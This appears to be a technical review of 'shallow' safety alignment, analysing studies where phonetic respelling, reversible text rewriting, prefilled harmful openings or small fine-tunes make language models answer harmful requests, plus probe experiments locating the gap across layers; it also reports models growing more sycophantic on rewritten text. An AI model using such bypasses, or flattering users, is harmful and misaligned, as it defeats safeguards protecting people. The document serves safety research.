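# Shallow safety alignment in representation space: the gap between what pre-training knows and what safety training reaches

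## What "shallow" means for safety training

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses depends on the request's form as well as its meaning. A model may refuse a request in standard spelling, then answer it after a user respells a few words phonetically. The answer is usually on topic, so the model has clearly interpreted the request correctly. One explanation is that safety training is "shallow", meaning that it reaches fewer forms of text, and less of the model's internal processing, than the much larger pre-training before it. However, researchers use "shallow" in several senses, and the explanation depends on which one they mean.

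Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, give a clear case of the failure. They rewrote 460 harmful prompts in a mix of Hindi and English in Roman letters, as people do in text messages, and then respelled the sensitive words phonetically (a harmless example is "dezain" for "design"). The harmful compliance rate, the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, rose from 34% with ordinary spelling to 63% with respelling in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly available model. Among the answers that were not refusals, the proportion that addressed the request barely changed, from 98% to 95%. The harmful compliance rate in plain English was only 6%, so mixing the languages and respelling the words each raised it considerably.

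### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a misspelled word tends not to be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces called sub-words. "Dezain" therefore becomes a few fragments, none of which has much to do with design.

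The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Broadly speaking, hidden states in the first layers reflect separate word fragments, while those some layers later carry the combined meaning of the word and the sentence. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next one.

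Depth can therefore mean either token depth, which is how far into the response something happens, or layer depth, which is how far through the model's layers it happens.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text, including chat messages and many kinds of misspelling. The pre-trained model will continue almost any text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then train it on far less data, showing it instructions paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a simpler relative, direct preference optimisation). Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that concerns refusing harmful requests,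 and the aligned model is the finished product. A canonical input is a request in standard spelling and form, and a perturbed input is a request with the same meaning in a non-standard form.

Researchers use a linear probe to find out what information the hidden states hold at a given layer. They collect prompts labelled harmful or harmless and record a hidden state h for each, often an average over the prompt's tokens. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the layer holds information about harm that a weighted sum can pick out. This does not show that later layers use the information, as Aswal and Jaiswal acknowledge about their own probes.

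### Shallow in tokens

The best-known sense of "shallow" concerns token depth. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the response. They compared the pre-trained and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a pre-written harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p is the aligned model's distribution, q is the pre-trained model's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence was high at the first few positions and far lower afterwards.

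In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues forced the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned in pre-training that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and make a model look safe by only raising the probability of a few opening words.

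Some arithmetic explains why the shortcut passes ordinary tests. Write x for a request and h for a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one, multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Training can push this product to zero by pushing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. A tester who lets such a model answer freely will see only refusals, but the model will still complete a harmful answer if someone supplies the opening token. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and given forty tokens, in 57.0%. Further training on examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through reduced these figures to 2.8% and 4.5%.

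The pattern also appears in models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later on. They attribute the decline to training signals that weaken along the response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that each training step leaves the probabilities at late positions close to those of the pre-trained model and that the effect persists over many steps. However, the pattern depends on how developers train the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before answering, and in that model the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions spreads over the whole assessment and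 peaks around the token that states the decision.

### Shallow in layers, and shallow in form

Safety training might also be shallow in layers, changing the processing only in a band near the output. This sense of "shallow" conflicts with ordinary neural-network usage, where the shallow layers are the early ones, next to the input, and a failure in late layers is a deep failure. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) follows the ordinary usage. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, it reports almost no separation between safe and unsafe behaviour in "shallow" layers 0 to 6, near-complete separation in layers 15 to 23, and somewhat less in the last two.

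Safety training can also be called "shallow" because of how little of the model it changed. If it altered only a few layers next to the output, the many layers that interpret the request remain much as pre-training left them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautiously states a "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some later training alters refusals more readily than it alters a model's broader representations of knowledge and reasoning. The survey adds that the layers responsible may differ between models, and that finding refusal in a few components does not mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Aswal and Jaiswal found that a probe trained on standard English kept working on respelled prompts up to the middle layers but failed in later ones, which invites an interpretation of shallowness in terms of layers.

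A model can also be shallow in form, meaning that its refusals depend on surface features of the request, such as spelling or script, even when the meaning stays the same. A tester can establish this from the model's behaviour alone.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several more findings as examples of shallowness: safety behaviour that depends on a small fraction of the neurons, refusal that depends on a single direction in hidden-state space, and alignment that can be undone by fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples. Qi and colleagues had already noted that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional", and they mentioned whether safety survives later fine-tuning as another dimension.

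None of the three main senses implies another. The same layers run for every output token, so a change confined to the top five layers, which is shallow in layers, could still be deep in tokens and alter the probabilities at every position of a long answer. Training could also adjust the weights in all 32 layers but shift only the first few words of the response. The KL measurement doesn't show which layers changed, because it is computed from output probabilities rather than hidden states.

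A model with shallow safety training can carry a usable signal that its answer is harmful and continue the answer anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's hidden states partway through a harmful answer. At the last generated token, harmful and harmless answers are hard to tell apart. But if the experimenters insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the hidden state there, the two separate, and the separation grows clearer as the answer gets longer.

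Whether safety training works across different forms of a request is independent of its depth in tokens or layers. A model whose safety training affected only the first output tokens might still refuse a harmful request under every spelling, provided that those tokens depend on the request's meaning. The repaired Llama 2 is deeper in tokens, but its extra training varied how much of a harmful answer came before the refusal, not how the request was spelled, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do better on perturbed inputs. A model could also fail on respelled requests because of its early layers. If they don't properly recombine the fragments of a sensitive word, the later layers receive a poor input and may fail to detect the danger, even if safety training changed them thoroughly.

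### Where the explanation comes from

The idea that a model can understand requests it has not learned to refuse goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which called it "mismatched generalization". Pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. When a request relies on those abilities, the model may comply instead of refusing. The paper tested commercial models without access to their weights or training data, and described its confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

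Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran a more controlled test. They rewrote text by an artificial, reversible rule, outside anything in ordinary language. At first Llama-3-8B-Instruct could do nothing with the rewritten text: it scored 0% on three standard task benchmarks and gave no harmful answers either. The researchers then fine-tuned it on rewritten material that was entirely harmless. Afterwards its scores on rewritten tasks came within about three percentage points of its scores on the originals. Its harmful compliance rate was 1.7% for ordinary requests and 40.3% for rewritten ones. (With rewritten harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data, the second figure rose to 67.7%. The paper's headline fine-tuning results for other models include such examples, so the harmless-only run is the cleaner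 evidence.)

Refusals of harmful requests in ordinary text hardly declined, so the general weakening of refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect also appeared without any weight changes. When Gemini 3 Flash learned the rule from examples in its prompt, its harmful compliance rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0% to 12.0% under the same procedure, so the size of the gap varies a great deal between models. Harmful compliance also doesn't always track understanding. When Li and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the rewritten text, the fine-tuned Llama's task scores fell almost to zero, but it still gave harmful answers to 36% of requests.

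The experiment supports the general idea of mismatched generalization, that a model can become competent in a new form of text without its refusals extending to that form. It fits the respelling puzzle less exactly, because these models learned the new form after their safety training, whereas the informal spellings in the puzzle were probably already in the pre-training data. Li and colleagues also leave open whether their models recover the ordinary meaning internally or learn some looser mapping from rewritten questions to answers. They connect their result to Qi's shallow alignment, which they take to suggest that safety training may not "deeply reshape latent structure". That is a claim about hidden states, but Qi measured output probabilities.

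### Four claims

Applied to respelled requests, the explanation breaks up into four claims:

- (A) Understanding survives perturbation. The model's answer to a perturbed input still addresses the request.
- (B) The safety-relevant representations of canonical and perturbed inputs part above some layer, having stayed close together below it.
- (C) That parting causes the missing refusals.
- (D) Safety fine-tuning, rather than pre-training, is the reason the representations part.

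Aswal and Jaiswal defend a version of all four claims and call the result a "structural gap" between pre-training and alignment. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and the earlier ones can be true even if the later ones are false.

Claim A is about behaviour, and testers can check it by reading the answers. It does not guarantee B, because the hidden states might mark both versions of a request as harmful at every layer, and the refusal might fail only when the model converts its final hidden state into scores for words.

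The gap between B and C is harder to close. Late hidden states prepare the next token, so they will tend to differ between a model that is about to comply and one that is about to refuse, whatever the cause. A probe's failure in the late layers might therefore be a consequence of the missing refusal. To show that the divergence in hidden states causes the missing refusal, experimenters have to alter those states, or the layers that produce them, and see whether the refusals return.

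Testing claim D requires comparing the pre-trained and aligned versions of one model on the same pairs of inputs. If the representations already diverge in the pre-trained model, and at the same layer, then safety fine-tuning did not create the divergence. A weaker form of D would still hold, that safety fine-tuning failed to repair it. Aswal and Jaiswal support the stronger form largely by observing that developers usually build alignment data from text in standard spelling, and they say only that such data "might not cover" informal respellings.

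## Models understand altered requests that they fail to refuse

To test claim A, that understanding survives perturbation, researchers have to measure both how well a model performs harmless tasks and how often it gives harmful answers on the same altered text. If harmful answers become common while task scores remain steady, confusion can't explain why the model fails to refuse. Li and colleagues designed their study of artificially rewritten text to measure both.

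For each model, the researchers recorded scores on harmless tasks in ordinary text (Uₒ) and rewritten text (Uₜ), and rates of compliance with harmful requests in ordinary text (Aₒ) and rewritten text (Aₜ). If refusals carried over to rewritten text as well as ability did, Uₜ − Uₒ and Aₜ − Aₒ would both be close to zero. The researchers call it "alignment–utility asymmetry" when task scores hold up much better than refusals do.

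The harmless tasks came from three standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The harmful requests were 100 items from AdvBench. The rewriting rule is reversible, so the researchers could turn every answer back into English before scoring it. Two language models then rated each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the answer counted as harmful only if both gave it at least 3. A human annotator checked 100 of these verdicts and judged 96 correct.

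In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned five models on rewritten material, a tenth of which was harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives results after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Model | GSM8K score, ordinary text | GSM8K score, rewritten text | Harmful compliance, ordinary text | Harmful compliance, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
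| Gemma-7B-it | 54.7% | 55.3% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0% | 88.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.7% | 54.0% | 80.3% | 78.0% |

Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini solved about as many maths problems in rewritten text as in ordinary text, but their compliance with harmful requests rose by 51 to 64 percentage points. OpenAI's fine-tuning service has its own safety checks, but they did not prevent the rise in GPT-4.1 mini. Mistral can't show the same contrast between ability and refusal, because it already complied with four out of five harmful requests in ordinary text.

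Qwen's results are harder to interpret because its maths score collapsed, while its ARC-Challenge score only fell from 75.0% to 68.3%. It seems to have still understood rewritten text in general and failed specifically on rewritten maths problems.

Llama's two scores after fine-tuning are close partly because the training lowered its score on ordinary GSM8K problems, which was 77.7% beforehand.

Exam questions are also unlike harmful requests, which usually ask for an open-ended explanation. Li and colleagues therefore took 100 AdvBench requests and replaced only the harmful aim, keeping the subject, structure and approximate length. One became a request for a how-to article on protecting endangered species. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer coherently fulfilled the request. Rewriting these harmless requests lowered the success rate by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points in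 the four models tested, including Qwen (85.3% to 83.7%). This comparison is better evidence for claim A than the benchmark scores, because the harmless and harmful requests call for the same kind of answer.

It also helps explain why Llama kept giving harmful answers to noisy text after its task scores had fallen almost to zero. At a noise level of 30%, human readers found that 44% of its answers to harmful requests were at least partly on topic, as were 40% of its answers to the matched harmless ones. The model apparently still got the gist of many requests, which is enough to write a general article but not to do arithmetic.

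The asymmetry also appears in larger models. Rewriting the requests raised harmful compliance from 2% to 63% in Llama-3-70B and from 11% to 67% in Gemma-4-31B, while none of their task scores changed by more than four points. Behaviors other than refusal are affected too. Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the rule from examples in its prompt, agreed with a user's stated opinion over the reference answer in 52.0% of ordinary cases and 68.7% of rewritten ones. Its rate of stereotyped answers to questions that lacked the necessary evidence rose from 2.0% to 15.7%. If these failures have the same cause as the missing refusals, the problem affects later training in general, not only safety fine-tuning.

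### Whether the fine-tuning wore the refusals away

The main objection to these results is that the models complied mainly because training weakened their refusals in general, rather than because the text had an unusual form. This is unlikely for Llama, because after training on harmless material alone, its harmful compliance was 1.7% in ordinary text and 40.3% in rewritten text. General weakening probably accounts for some of GPT-4.1 mini's 74.3% harmful compliance in rewritten text, because its rate in ordinary text rose from 0% to 13.3% after training on data that included harmful examples.

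A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In the harmless-only run, every rewritten request in the training data came with a helpful answer, so Llama may have learned to answer any rewritten request while still refusing harmful requests in ordinary text.

In the first of two controls, Li and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the training data. When these examples were in ordinary text, harmful compliance with rewritten requests stayed almost the same, at 38.3%, whereas the same examples in rewritten form cut it to 8.3%. Practice at refusing in ordinary text therefore did not carry over to rewritten requests. However, rewritten refusals would also break a habit of answering everything in that form, so this control doesn't rule out such a habit as the cause of the compliance.

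In the other control, Llama was trained to write out each rewritten request in plain English before responding. Harmful compliance fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, and the same change in Gemma lowered it from 49.3% to 20.7%. Both models refused much more often once they had the plain wording, so the training is unlikely to have simply erased their tendency to refuse. The result fits the idea that refusals depend on the form of a request, though it could also mean that the models had a habit of answering rewritten text that weakened when plain text appeared.

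In the main experiment, the models wrote out harmless questions in plain English before answering them but did not write out harmful requests. This difference could have produced an asymmetry by itself. When the researchers dropped the step for both kinds of request, Llama still complied with 41.3% of the harmful ones, so the different formats did not create the effect.

A model that fails to refuse an altered request may not have understood it. In one harmless-only run, Llama complied with 41% of rewritten harmful requests, refused 10% and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. Those unclear answers are poor evidence that it understood the requests.

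Li and colleagues gave commercial models about 10,000 tokens of rewritten examples to learn from in the prompt, without changing the weights, and then posed new requests. When a tenth of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, harmful compliance rose to 43.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and 12.0% in Claude 4 Sonnet. When all the examples were harmless, it rose from 1% to 11% in Gemini and from 0% to 28% in Claude. Most of Gemini's increase therefore depended on the harmful examples. Claude complied more often without them, perhaps because harmful examples in the prompt trigger refusals.

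The harmless-only figures are imprecise because they are based on 100 requests per model, but they show that the effect can occur without altered weights or harmful demonstrations. The models may still have learned a habit of answering from the prompt, which consisted of rewritten questions followed by helpful answers.

Other commercial models behaved differently. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of rewritten harmful requests in the main setting and refused 70% of them in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to the rewritten prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to changes in the provider's filtering. Filters may act before the model answers, so these results are weak evidence of how far the models' own refusals generalise.

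### Requests the model can already read

Phonetic respelling avoids the problem of a learned habit, because models can read it without being taught. Aswal and Jaiswal found that harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B rose from 0.06 in plain English to 0.63 in respelled Hindi–English, with relevance near 0.95. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar rise, from 0.10 to 0.50, with relevance at 0.99. Gemma and Mistral fit this pattern less well. Respelling lowered Gemma's harmful compliance from 0.65 to 0.55 and left Mistral's at 0.68, while relevance fell to 0.65 in Gemma and 0.74 in Mistral.

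Relevance is the share of on-topic answers once refusals are excluded. It therefore can't show whether a model understood the requests it refused, and Llama answered a different set of requests in each form. An on-topic answer can still get the details wrong, so relevance is a weaker measure of understanding than a task score.

Even so, the Llama result is good evidence for claim A. The model gave harmful answers to most of the respelled prompts, and nearly all its answers addressed the request. The claim is only partly true for Gemma, since about a third of its answers to respelled prompts did not address the request. Gemma's understanding and harmful compliance both dropped, as one would expect if respelling made some requests unreadable to it.

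In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) of Palo Alto Networks tested comprehension more directly. They broke up 20 safety-related words and asked five models what each word referred to. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B 45%, Mistral-7B 40%, Qwen-3-4B 35% and Gemma-3-4B 30%.

These figures are difficult to interpret. There is no estimate of how often a model would get a word right by chance, for example by guessing from one surviving fragment. With only 20 words, the 45% score means nine correct answers, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 26% to 66%. But the models saw each word without the request around it. A full sentence supplies many more clues, so a model that fails on an isolated word may still understand the request. The test shows that some broken words remain readable, but it is much weaker evidence for claim A than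 the matched harmless requests.

### What safety-training data contain

If models can read altered requests, the obvious reason they fail to refuse them is that safety training contained no such requests. Li, Wu and Liu searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) and found no deliberate use of look-alike characters, spaces inside words or erratic capital letters.

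The researchers tested their detector on altered prompts they had made themselves. It caught every prompt with swapped characters and 99% of those with erratic capitals. It also caught every prompt with at least ten added spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. The scan could therefore have missed lightly altered requests. It also did not look for phonetic respellings, so its results do not apply directly to the prompts that Aswal and Jaiswal used. Public datasets may well contain ordinary typing errors too, but the researchers were not counting those.

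Within those limits, the absence of detectable alterations is convincing. If the 30,000 examples were a random sample, finding none would put their true share below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A developer who relied on these datasets would give a model almost no practice at refusing heavily altered requests.

But the companies that made the tested models have not made their safety data public, and Li, Wu and Liu acknowledge that the public datasets are only stand-ins. A company might add altered requests to its data automatically, or collect them from attempts to break earlier models. If a model trained on such requests still failed, its failure could not be explained by safety training that never covered them. The cause might then be too few examples, or a kind of training that doesn't generalise well from them.

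The absence of altered examples doesn't fully explain the failure, even for a model trained only on clean text. Safety training can't include every wording of a harmful request, yet models refuse many wordings they have never seen. A full explanation must also account for why refusals extend to new phrasings but not to new spellings. Adding altered requests to safety training tests the missing-examples explanation better than counting them in public data.

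### How models rebuild words

Research on sub-word fragments suggests why models still understand altered requests. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found in *From Tokens to Words* that models reassemble fragments into whole words internally, mostly in the early and middle layers. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats", and split them into several tokens. After each layer, they checked whether the last fragment's hidden state was closer to the original word's vector than to any other in the model's vocabulary.

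In the first few layers, the hidden state rarely matched the original word. The match rate then rose to more than 80% around layer 15 of 32. For 93.2% of the split words, the hidden state matched the original word in at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues propose that this happens in two steps. First, attention, which moves information between tokens, collects information from the earlier fragments into the last one in layers 1 and 2. The feedforward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, then supplies a representation of the whole word.

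When the researchers swapped, deleted or added a letter in a word, the hidden state matched the correctly spelled word only about 40% of the time, roughly half the rate for words they had split into fragments but spelled correctly. Splitting a word keeps all its letters in order, but respelling it can change both the letters and the fragments, so results for split words probably overstate how well a model recovers a respelled word.

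Later work shows that a model's ability to recover a split word depends on how the word is split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) measured how closely the hidden state for a split word resembled the one for the intact word near the end of Llama-2-7B. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of words with the closest resemblance, and 24% of the time in the fifth with the least. The model could recover "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". After the second split, its predictions for the next token included "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" were the start of a new word like "draft" or "diet".

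Busigin and Pinter also showed that early layers cause the reconstruction. They took a run in which the model recovered one word and copied its attention output at layer 1 (counting from 0) into a run in which the model failed to recover another word. This single replacement moved the second run 53% of the way to representing the first run's word. Across twelve models, reconstruction took place mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. They tested only English words that normally form one token, so their measurements do not cover phonetic respellings.

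Early layers seem to matter for artificial rewriting too. Li and colleagues switched off the changes that fine-tuning had made to different groups of layers in Llama-3-8B. Without the changes to the first eight layers, the model's success at turning rewritten text back into plain English fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, while its scores on ordinary text did not fall. With only the changes to those eight layers, it decoded 48.7% of the text but solved 17.3% of the tasks, compared with 57.0% with all the changes. The model needed the changes to its early layers to decode the rewritten text, but it also needed changes to later layers to solve tasks with it.

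Pre-training alone may not teach models to read broken text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compared successive training stages of the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families on instructions split into single-character tokens. The pre-trained models produced garbled output, with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". The models gave coherent answers only after supervised fine-tuning.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on word reconstruction. Kaplan and colleagues usually split words into a few pieces and looked for the word inside the model, whereas *Broken Tokens?* split the whole instruction into single characters and judged the written answer. A pre-trained model continues text in the style it is given, so it might recover the words and still write in broken fragments. Either way, the result complicates the idea that understanding comes from pre-training and later training fails to match it,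 because some of the ability to act on broken text seems to come from later training. If so, later training extended general instruction-following to unusual forms of text, but not refusals.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) studies the same ability in aligned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and attributes it to the model recovering whole words internally. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the ability varies widely between models, languages and tasks, and that stronger models are not necessarily better at it. Results for English words may therefore not hold for Hindi–English prompts in Roman letters.

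Word reconstruction makes claim A plausible, but it also makes the missing refusals harder to explain. If the early layers fully restored a respelled sensitive word, the later layers would receive much the same input as they do for the standard spelling, and the model should refuse. The restoration may be only partial. The rest of the sentence might then provide enough context for a relevant answer, while the sensitive word is represented too weakly to trigger a refusal. Alternatively, the early layers may restore the word well enough, and the model may process the two spellings differently only in the later layers that turn the content of a request into a decision to answer or refuse. These two explanations would produce different patterns in the hidden states, and researchers can look for them by training a probe on canonical inputs and testing it on perturbed ones, layer by layer.

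## Layer-wise probes of canonical and perturbed inputs

If a model's early layers restore a respelled word only partially, a linear probe trained on canonical inputs should do worse on perturbed inputs in every later layer. If the early layers restore the word well and the model treats the two spellings differently only later, the probe should work on perturbed inputs in the middle layers and fail on them near the output. Claim B, that the safety-relevant representations diverge above some layer, predicts this late failure. Two groups of researchers have run such a test on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got different results.

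### Probes on respelled prompts

Aswal and Jaiswal used four sets of 460 prompts. One set contained harmful requests in English, and another contained the same requests in respelled Hindi–English. For the harmless sets, they took ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public dataset, and had a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini convert them into the same two forms.

The researchers ran every prompt through the model and recorded the hidden states after each layer. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states across each prompt's tokens and used logistic regression to fit a linear probe that separated harmful from harmless English prompts. They tested each probe on held-out English prompts using five-fold cross-validation. They also applied the English probes to the perturbed prompts without changing the weights w or the constant b.

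The transfer gap at layer l is

Δₗ = (accuracy on English prompts at layer l) − (accuracy on perturbed prompts at layer l).

Half of the prompts are harmful, so a probe that guesses, or gives every prompt the same label, has an accuracy of 0.50. A gap of about 0.50 therefore means a near-perfect English probe does no better than guessing on perturbed prompts.

| Layers | Accuracy on English prompts | Accuracy on perturbed prompts | Transfer gap |
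|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | about 0.99 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| 7–17 | about 0.99 | up to about 0.99 | below 0.05 |
| 24–32 | about 0.99 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Transfer fails at the embedding layer, which holds the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any processing. It fails because the fragments of a respelled word have different vectors from the word itself, and the model has not combined them yet. Claim B's description of representations that stay close together up to some layer therefore doesn't fit the very bottom of the model. Transfer becomes good by layer 7, which agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that models rebuild split words in roughly layers 2 to 10 of a 32-layer model.

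Aswal and Jaiswal identify layer 17 as the critical layer, the last one before transfer begins to fail. Accuracy then declines, settling near 0.50 at layer 24. They put the accuracy gap over layers 18–32 at 0.30 to 0.50, so the English probes probably still classified about 70% of perturbed prompts correctly just after layer 17.

Accuracy could fall steeply even if the hidden states changed gradually. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so hidden states tend to change gradually, but accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. If the scores of all the harmful prompts drift down steadily from layer to layer, accuracy will stay near 0.99 until the scores approach the threshold, then drop quickly as most of them cross it within a few layers. The exact number 17 also depends on how large a gap one tolerates, and it comes from one model and one pair of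 languages.

### Probes on matched requests

Li and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it to read their artificially rewritten text. They prepared each harmful request and a harmless counterpart in both ordinary and rewritten form. They trained probes on a separate set of ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then applied the probes to the rewritten requests without retraining.

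They measured the probe's performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 100% means a perfect ranking, and 50% means a ranking no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold used to classify a prompt as harmful.

On ordinary text, the probes reached an AUC of about 99% in layers 16–20. On rewritten text, they reached about 50% in layers 0–7 and about 80% in layers 16–20. Li and colleagues conclude that the model registers harm later and less distinctly in rewritten text. The figures for layers 16–20 show that harm is less distinct, but it is less clear that the model registers it later, because Li and colleagues give no figure for ordinary text in layers 0–7. They also report nothing above layer 20, so their results can't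 show whether transfer fails again near the output.

The two experiments overlap at layers 16 and 17, and their different measures can't explain why their results disagree there. If a probe's threshold flags a share t of the harmful prompts and clears a share s of the harmless ones, its AUC is at least t × s, because every flagged harmful prompt scores higher than every cleared harmless one. A transfer gap below 0.05 means that Aswal and Jaiswal's probes had an accuracy of at least 0.94 on perturbed prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, their AUC was therefore at least 0.88, compared with Li's 80%.

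One likely reason is that the two studies changed different amounts of text. Aswal and Jaiswal's respelling altered about 4.5 tokens per prompt, or 11% of the prompt, and left the rest as readable Hindi or English, while Li and colleagues' rule changed the text throughout.

Their model had also learned the rule only recently, and it may not have finished decoding the text by layer 20. Switching off the fine-tuning changes in layers 16–23 lowered the model's success rate at writing out the plain English from 85.3% to 70.0%. Switching them off in layers 24–31 instead lowered it to 74.3%, so the later layers still contributed to decoding.

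The choice of harmless prompts also affects what a probe detects. Li and colleagues used harmless requests that kept the subject and structure of the harmful ones, so a probe had to detect the harmful aim to tell them apart. Aswal and Jaiswal took their harmless prompts from a different dataset, which makes the classes easier to separate.

Li's result looks like partial restoration, and Aswal and Jaiswal's looks like good restoration followed by a late divergence. Each result could hold for the kind of text it was measured on. But the main evidence for claim B is the late fall in accuracy to 0.50, which can have several causes.

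### Threshold shift

A probe's accuracy can fall to chance even though its scores still rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Suppose the probe labels a prompt harmful if its score, w·h + b, is above 0. The table shows two ways accuracy could drop to 50%.

| Inputs | Score of harmful prompts | Score of harmless prompts | Accuracy with the cut at 0 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | +2 | −2 | 100% | 100% |
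| Perturbed, scores shifted | −1 | −5 | 50% | 100% |
| Perturbed, difference lost | −3 | −3 | 50% | 50% |

In the shifted case, the probe labels every perturbed prompt harmless and so gets half of them right. The harmful prompts still score four points higher than the harmless ones, the same gap as in canonical form. Moving the decision threshold from 0 to −3 restores perfect accuracy, which no threshold could do if the difference were lost.

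A shift of this kind needs only a change that affects all perturbed prompts alike. Suppose that writing a prompt in respelled Hindi–English adds the same vector d to its hidden state, whatever the request. The new score is

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d,

so every score moves by the same amount, w·d, which is −3 in the example. Training on standard English gives the probe no reason to ignore d, because none of its training prompts contain it.

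Perturbation could also move the information to a different direction. In a two-dimensional example, canonical harmful prompts are at (2, 0) and canonical harmless ones at (−2, 0), so the probe learns to use the first coordinate. If perturbed harmful prompts are at (0, 2) and perturbed harmless ones at (0, −2), the probe gives both a score of 0, and accuracy and AUC both fall to chance. But a new probe trained on perturbed prompts would separate them perfectly using the second coordinate.

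AUC would distinguish a shift from a change of direction or a loss of information, and a newly trained probe would distinguish the last two from each other. Aswal and Jaiswal report only the accuracy of the English probes, so their late-layer result fits all three. Which one occurred matters for claim B. If information about harm is lost or changes direction, the safety-relevant representations of the two forms clearly differ. If there is only a shift, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is intact, and the two forms differ only by an offset unrelated to harm.

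The information may not be lost altogether. The model's answers to respelled prompts were nearly always on topic, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different topics, so the model must hold some information that would help to separate the two sets. That information need not be in the prompt's late-layer hidden states. While the model writes its answer, attention at each layer reads the prompt's hidden states at that depth, so the answer can pick up the topic in the middle layers.

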